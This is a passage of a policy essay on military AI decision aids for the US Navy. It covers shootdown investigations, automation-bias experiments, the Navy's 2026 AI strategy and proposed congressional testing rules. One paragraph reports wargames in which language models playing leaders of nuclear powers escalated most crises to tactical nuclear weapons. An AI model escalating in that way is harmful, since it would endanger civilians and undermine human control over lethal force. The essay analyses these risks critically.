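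The investigation held the captain responsible and found the decision wrong given all the information available. In a short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. Training clearly mattered, since Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But the summary does not discuss the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

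The identification system and the crew both failed, but the most avoidable failure was that the crew thought the system was working. Had they known it was down, they could have asked the carrier which jets were still in the air. Instead, they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of a threat. Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times connects the incident with Overmatch, but Overmatch's software will also have to show a commander when information is old or missing.

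### What experiments show about automation bias

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's advice from the effects of gunfire, fatigue and broken equipment. They measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They also measure the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

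*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest such study in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which might be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

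In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
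| Rejected right AI advice, share of all AI trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to follow the AI into an error. They also paid more attention to how well-tested an adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain this, but they did not test it. The cadets were also much better at the task, while the civilians did little better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for performance in the practice rounds, but that may not account for the whole difference in skill. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

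More surprisingly, both groups rejected correct suggestions far more often than they accepted wrong ones, and the cadets were no better than the civilians in this respect. Some participants may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of the AI, but the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

The results probably understate the danger of automation bias on a ship. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so their AI erred far more often than any system the Navy would field. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get a thousand tracks right has more reason to trust it than a cadet in a 12-minute survey, and less practice at catching its mistakes. The experiment also could not measure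 errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

### When speed helps, and when an aid can correct the crew

Decision aids that challenge a crew's judgment could prevent some of these accidents. On Vincennes, software could have compared the spoken reports of a descent with the radar data and warned that they disagreed. After the shootdown, Crowe proposed a simpler aid, a label on the large screen showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. On Gettysburg, a warning about stale transponder data might have prompted the crew to call the carrier. In both cases, correct information was available somewhere in the force. An aid would have helped the Patriot crew less if it had relied on the same faulty criteria and missing transponder reply.

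Commanders have good reasons to want speed. In May 1987 Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy then made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. The Vincennes investigation lists the Stark attack among the things on Rogers's mind. Faster software can also replace much staff work. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, which Overmatch has also fielded, to select targets. They performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 support staff.

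But speed helps most early in the sensor-to-shooter chain, because approving fire faster gives up the time gained by earlier detection. The Patriot crew had a minute and used it to fire, though waiting would probably have corrected the computer's error. Rogers knew about the approaching aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds but spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. Software that saved him time on the gunboats would have helped only if he, or someone he trusted, had used that time to check the aircraft's altitude.

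### Escalation at sea

A mistaken shot at an opponent's aircraft can start a wider fight. Escalation is inadvertent when a conflict worsens through actions whose effect on the opponent nobody intended or foresaw. Ordinary signals can contribute to it, as they did in the Vincennes case. The ship sent repeated warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but Fogarty found the wording ambiguous because a pilot could not tell which aircraft was meant. The airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and probably weren't listening. Officers on the ship took their silence as a sign of hostility. They also took an Iranian patrol plane's turn towards the ship as evidence of an attack, although its crew had told them that it was on a search mission and would stay clear.

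The first American account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had told the public the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. It was in fact climbing and inside the corridor. Analysts sent their preliminary results from the Aegis tapes five days after the shootdown. Iranian leaders were deciding how to respond in those first days, and they had good reason to think Washington's false account was a lie.

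Automation would make such an account harder to give and to believe. Suppose an American destroyer, its weapons set to fire automatically in self-defence, shoots down a Chinese surveillance drone. Chinese commanders would have to guess whether an admiral had ordered the shot, a captain had chosen the setting because he expected an attack, or the software had misread the drone's approach. An order, unlike a software error, would suggest that more attacks were coming. The Americans might need days to find out what had happened, but Chinese automated defences might respond within seconds.

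Researchers have explored such situations in games. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame in which the opposing forces made wide use of autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and most of the simulated crises came to involve tactical nuclear weapons.

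These games can reveal ways a crisis might escalate, but they can't show how likely that is in a real fleet. The players know nobody will die, and the designers decide how the autonomous systems behave. A language model playing a head of state also does a very different job from software that merges radar tracks, and the Navy has disclosed nothing to suggest that Overmatch gives a model authority over escalation. Games tend to leave out the small accidents that mattered in 1988 and 2024, such as a jammed gun, a helicopter landing at the wrong moment and a sailor misreading a flight schedule in the dark.

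## The Navy's 2026 AI strategy and the demand for testing and disclosure

The crews that shot down the airliner and the friendly jets had little time, and some of them used it badly. The Navy's latest AI policy, the seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about saving time. Acting Secretary of the Navy Hung Cao signed it, and the Navy released it on 14 July 2026. In the foreword, which MeriTalk quotes, Cao calls speed "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance". The strategy applies to the whole Department of the Navy, including Overmatch. While the department was finishing it, senators were drafting rules that would require the Pentagon to test military AI more realistically and record how it selects targets. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was asking Congress to cut the budget of its main testing office by two-thirds.

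### A cycle measured by the clock

The core of the strategy is a five-stage loop called the Bits2Effects Cycle, which GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* describes. For example, if a destroyer meets a kind of drone that its software doesn't recognise, the ship first saves the raw radar data automatically instead of discarding them. It then sends them to a processing centre, perhaps over a link that the enemy is jamming. Next, software marks how secret the data are and who may open them. Engineers then use the data to retrain the recognition model. Finally, the Navy tests the new model, sends it to the fleet and collects data on how it performs, and the cycle starts again.

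The Navy's main measure of success is "mean time to effect". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* defines this as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. In the drone example, it would be the time from when the radar first recorded the drone to when ships could recognise it. Since each stage depends on the one before, the Navy can also use the cycle to identify which stage is delaying the rest.

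The strategy also calls for language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units. A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and an agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. These systems would have to keep working when communications fail, and sailors and Marines would build their own applications on top of them. The Navy planned to start putting generative AI on ships by the end of 2026. It set the same deadline for adopting at least five AI capabilities relevant to its missions and for completing an authoritative register of its AI products.

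The Navy is also changing who may accept a risk. A new AI War Council, due by the same date, will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing data, classifying it and deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The department also intends to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Settling some of this in advance is sensible, because an admiral in a battle shouldn't have to wait for Washington's permission to share tracks with an ally. But the council would approve changes before anyone knew which model they would apply to or how well it worked. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, whereas a fairly junior official might now accept the risk of new decision-support software.

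### The case for moving fast

The Navy's strategy states that, under a "wartime footing", "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy took this judgment from the Pentagon-wide AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. An AI system is aligned if it does what its designers and users intend. In the earlier example of the unknown aircraft, the ranked list would be misaligned if it put firing first because a programmer had given too little weight to a friendly pilot's life.

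Recent combat is one reason for the hurry. Cao wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies in 2026 while learning and adapting unusually fast. An enemy that fires in waves can change its tactics between them, so a ship whose software takes a year to update will fight the later waves with outdated information. China is another reason. According to The Decoder, Georgetown University researchers found Chinese military procurement requests for AI that tracks ships and finds targets at sea. The Senate Appropriations Committee is also impatient. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine.

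Speed can also make a fleet safer. If the Navy had corrected equipment faults within days, it might have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown. Faster planning also does little harm. One Navy AI programme reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, which would leave officers plenty of time to check the plan.

These are good reasons to update software quickly, but they don't justify ranking the two risks the same way for every use. If a misaligned model orders the wrong spare part, a sailor can send it back, but if it labels an airliner as a fighter, the crew may have three minutes to find the mistake. The Navy could reasonably accept Hegseth's judgment for software that orders parts and reject it for software that identifies aircraft.

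### What mean time to effect leaves out

The measure tracks how quickly the Navy acts on data, but not whether the action was right. USS Vincennes destroyed the airliner about seven minutes after detecting it. The captain of USS Sides made better use of the data by judging the same aircraft harmless, but that decision produced no "effect" for the measure to time.

A single average could also mix response times with adaptation times, because the definition covers both. Updating a recognition model in days instead of months helps a crew, but cutting a commander's decision from four minutes to ten seconds may remove the only check on that model. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy wants to shrink the "observe, orient, decide, act loop" to "infinitesimally small numbers". That goal is reasonable for routing messages around jamming, but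 not for identifying an unknown aircraft.

Testing suffers most under such a measure, which counts the time a test takes but not its benefits. Suppose engineers can retrain the drone model in two days, and a realistic test would take another five. Skipping the test cuts the time to effect from seven days to two. Now suppose the new model mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, and the ship sees 50 friendly aircraft a day. It will raise a false alarm about every 20 days, and each one could lead the ship to shoot down a friendly jet. The test might have caught the fault, but for those five days the ship would have faced the new drone with old software. A captain under daily attack might sensibly take the untested update, but doing so in a quiet month would be reckless. Mean time to effect includes neither the model's error rate nor an estimate of how often the drones will come,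 and the captain needs both to choose well.

Fanelli said the Navy also judges AI projects by cost and operational effectiveness, but Fanelli's examples were about spending and time saved. A better set of measures would report the average time alongside false alarms, missed threats and the number of times crews overruled the software. The Navy could collect much of this through the cycle, since the fifth stage already sends operational data back to the engineers.

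Sailors also need to know what happens when the software stops. John Babick, writing for CIMSEC, argues that AI on a destroyer should be "bounded, transparent, and resilient", and asks whether losing it in a major battle would expose a weakness the crew had never trained for. A crew that normally identifies aircraft with an AI model may be slower without it than a crew that never had one. Mean time to effect would reflect the gain in speed while the model was running, but not the loss of skill.

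### Overmatch's own trade-off

Overmatch was working this way before Cao signed the strategy. Chen explains that a conventional programme takes four to six years to deliver a system, but the system arrives with thorough plans for training and maintenance. Overmatch gives up some of that preparation for speed. Commander Adams, its fielding lead, lists "the lack of robust training" among the risks and wants the Navy to accept "more risk than has been typical for new systems". Adams argues that sailors should get used to the software now so that they have little trouble with it in a future war.

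Adams's team created eight courses and trained 590 sailors in 2025. If all of those sailors came from the 20 ships it worked with, that is about 30 per ship. If each ship had all five systems and each sailor learned one, about six people per ship would know each system. Those six would have to cover watches around the clock and fill in for illness and transfers. The real distribution may be quite different, and sailors can also take online courses. But even on generous assumptions, a ship could easily have a night watch with nobody trained to use one of the systems.

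The total is also a poor measure of what the sailors can do. A sailor who has learned which button opens a display may not recognise that a track is ten minutes old. When software changes every few weeks, a course taken in March may also describe screens that have changed by June.

Chen's account gives numbers of ships, sailors and courses but no test results. GAO found a similar problem at the Pentagon level, where there was no framework for measuring progress on CJADC2. Neither shows that Overmatch's software works badly, and the Navy may have tested it thoroughly in secret. The Navy presumably learned a good deal from the 2023 trials with the Carl Vinson strike group, but to judge whether the extra risk is worth taking, Congress would need to know how often the software merges two aircraft into one track, how it behaves under jamming, and whether crews notice when it is wrong. The Navy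 could give the defence committees those results in a classified briefing without helping an enemy.

### The school in Minab

A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab during the 2026 war with Iran shows why such information matters after something goes wrong. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In the same war, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

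Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The military also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for target analysis and strike planning during the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. Overmatch has fielded its own version of Maven, but the strike does not show how Overmatch performs.

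A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams were presumably working at once and may have prepared some targets long before the war. It does show why knowing that "a human makes the final decision" isn't enough to judge how carefully a target was reviewed. The phrase would describe both an officer who spent an hour comparing recent images and one who spent 20 seconds approving a list.

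The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. By contrast, it published its investigation of the Vincennes shootdown in the same year as the shootdown. The possible explanations for Minab call for different remedies. If analysts used old images, the software should display each image's date and require a newer one before a strike. If officers ignored warnings, better software might have made no difference. If they trusted the machine too readily, the Pentagon may need to change its training or slow approvals. All three may have contributed, and without the findings neither Congress nor the Navy's crews can tell which to correct first.

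### What Congress would require

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. Several of its requirements would help in a case like Minab. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise the systems the draft covers, intervene, shut them down and take manual control if they fail. The systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to test them in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response. The draft would also write the directive's existing review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

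The repository may be the most useful of these. Identification systems had failed in exercises before the Patriot deaths, and the problem on Gettysburg also affected other ships. If crews had reported such faults to a common repository, someone reading the reports together might have recognised the pattern before anyone was killed. The power to intervene is necessary but would help less, since the officer in charge on Gettysburg had it and was slow to use it.

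The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the Republican majority accepted a framework that came mostly from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's provision on "ultimate human responsibility" is meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

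A House subcommittee's draft from May, published by the House Armed Services Committee, has sections titled "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" and "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". Another section would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Both chambers therefore began with some form of incident reporting. It is unclear from the House titles whether the updated policy would require intervention, targeting records or realistic tests, and the House considered many amendments before it passed the bill.

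The crucial question for Overmatch is whether the final law would cover software used for planning and proposing targets. The Senate's requirement to record target-selection logic suggests that it might, because much of that logic runs before anyone chooses a weapon. If Congress limited the rule to weapons, a separate command network would remain outside it, as it mostly does under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon could then have no record of why the software ranked a target first, even with perfect records of the missile's flight.

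Outside critics want Congress to go further. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for robust safeguards in the final bill. The Navy has publicly defended its speed. Barry Tanner, its acting chief information officer, said the strategy "formalizes the direction the Department has already been moving". That is true of Overmatch, but it doesn't address a request for test results.

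Congress already receives notices when the Pentagon waives the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon or changes the directive. The fiscal 2026 act requires a committee of senior officials to set policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also requires an assessment framework that could apply to the models in Overmatch. The waiver notices would not cover those models, because the Pentagon doesn't have to waive the senior reviews for a decision-support system that never needed them.

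### The test office and the stalled bill

The Senate draft would give much of the new work to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of major systems. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The services could do more of the testing themselves, but a service that has promised to deliver software quickly has more reason than an independent office to accept a short test.

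The office would have to work differently even with full funding, because it cannot organise a trial at sea for every update to Overmatch. Engineers could test routine updates against recorded data, including the tracks from past accidents, and get results within hours. The office could save full trials with real crews for changes in how software identifies aircraft or ranks options. This would delay some updates, but far fewer than a rule requiring full trials even for minor changes such as a new map colour.

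None of the proposed rules had become law by the autumn. On 14 July, the day the Navy released its strategy, a motion to begin debating the Senate bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Legis1 reported that Democrats blocked the motion because of the war with Iran, not the bill's AI provisions. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers do not appear to have published an agreed text by early December. If they fail to pass one before the current Congress ends in early January, both bills will lapse.

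A separate spending bill funds the test office. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated 15 November, was still awaiting markup, when committee members amend a bill and vote on it. The two-thirds cut was therefore still a proposal in mid-November, about six weeks before the Navy's deadline for starting to put generative AI on ships.
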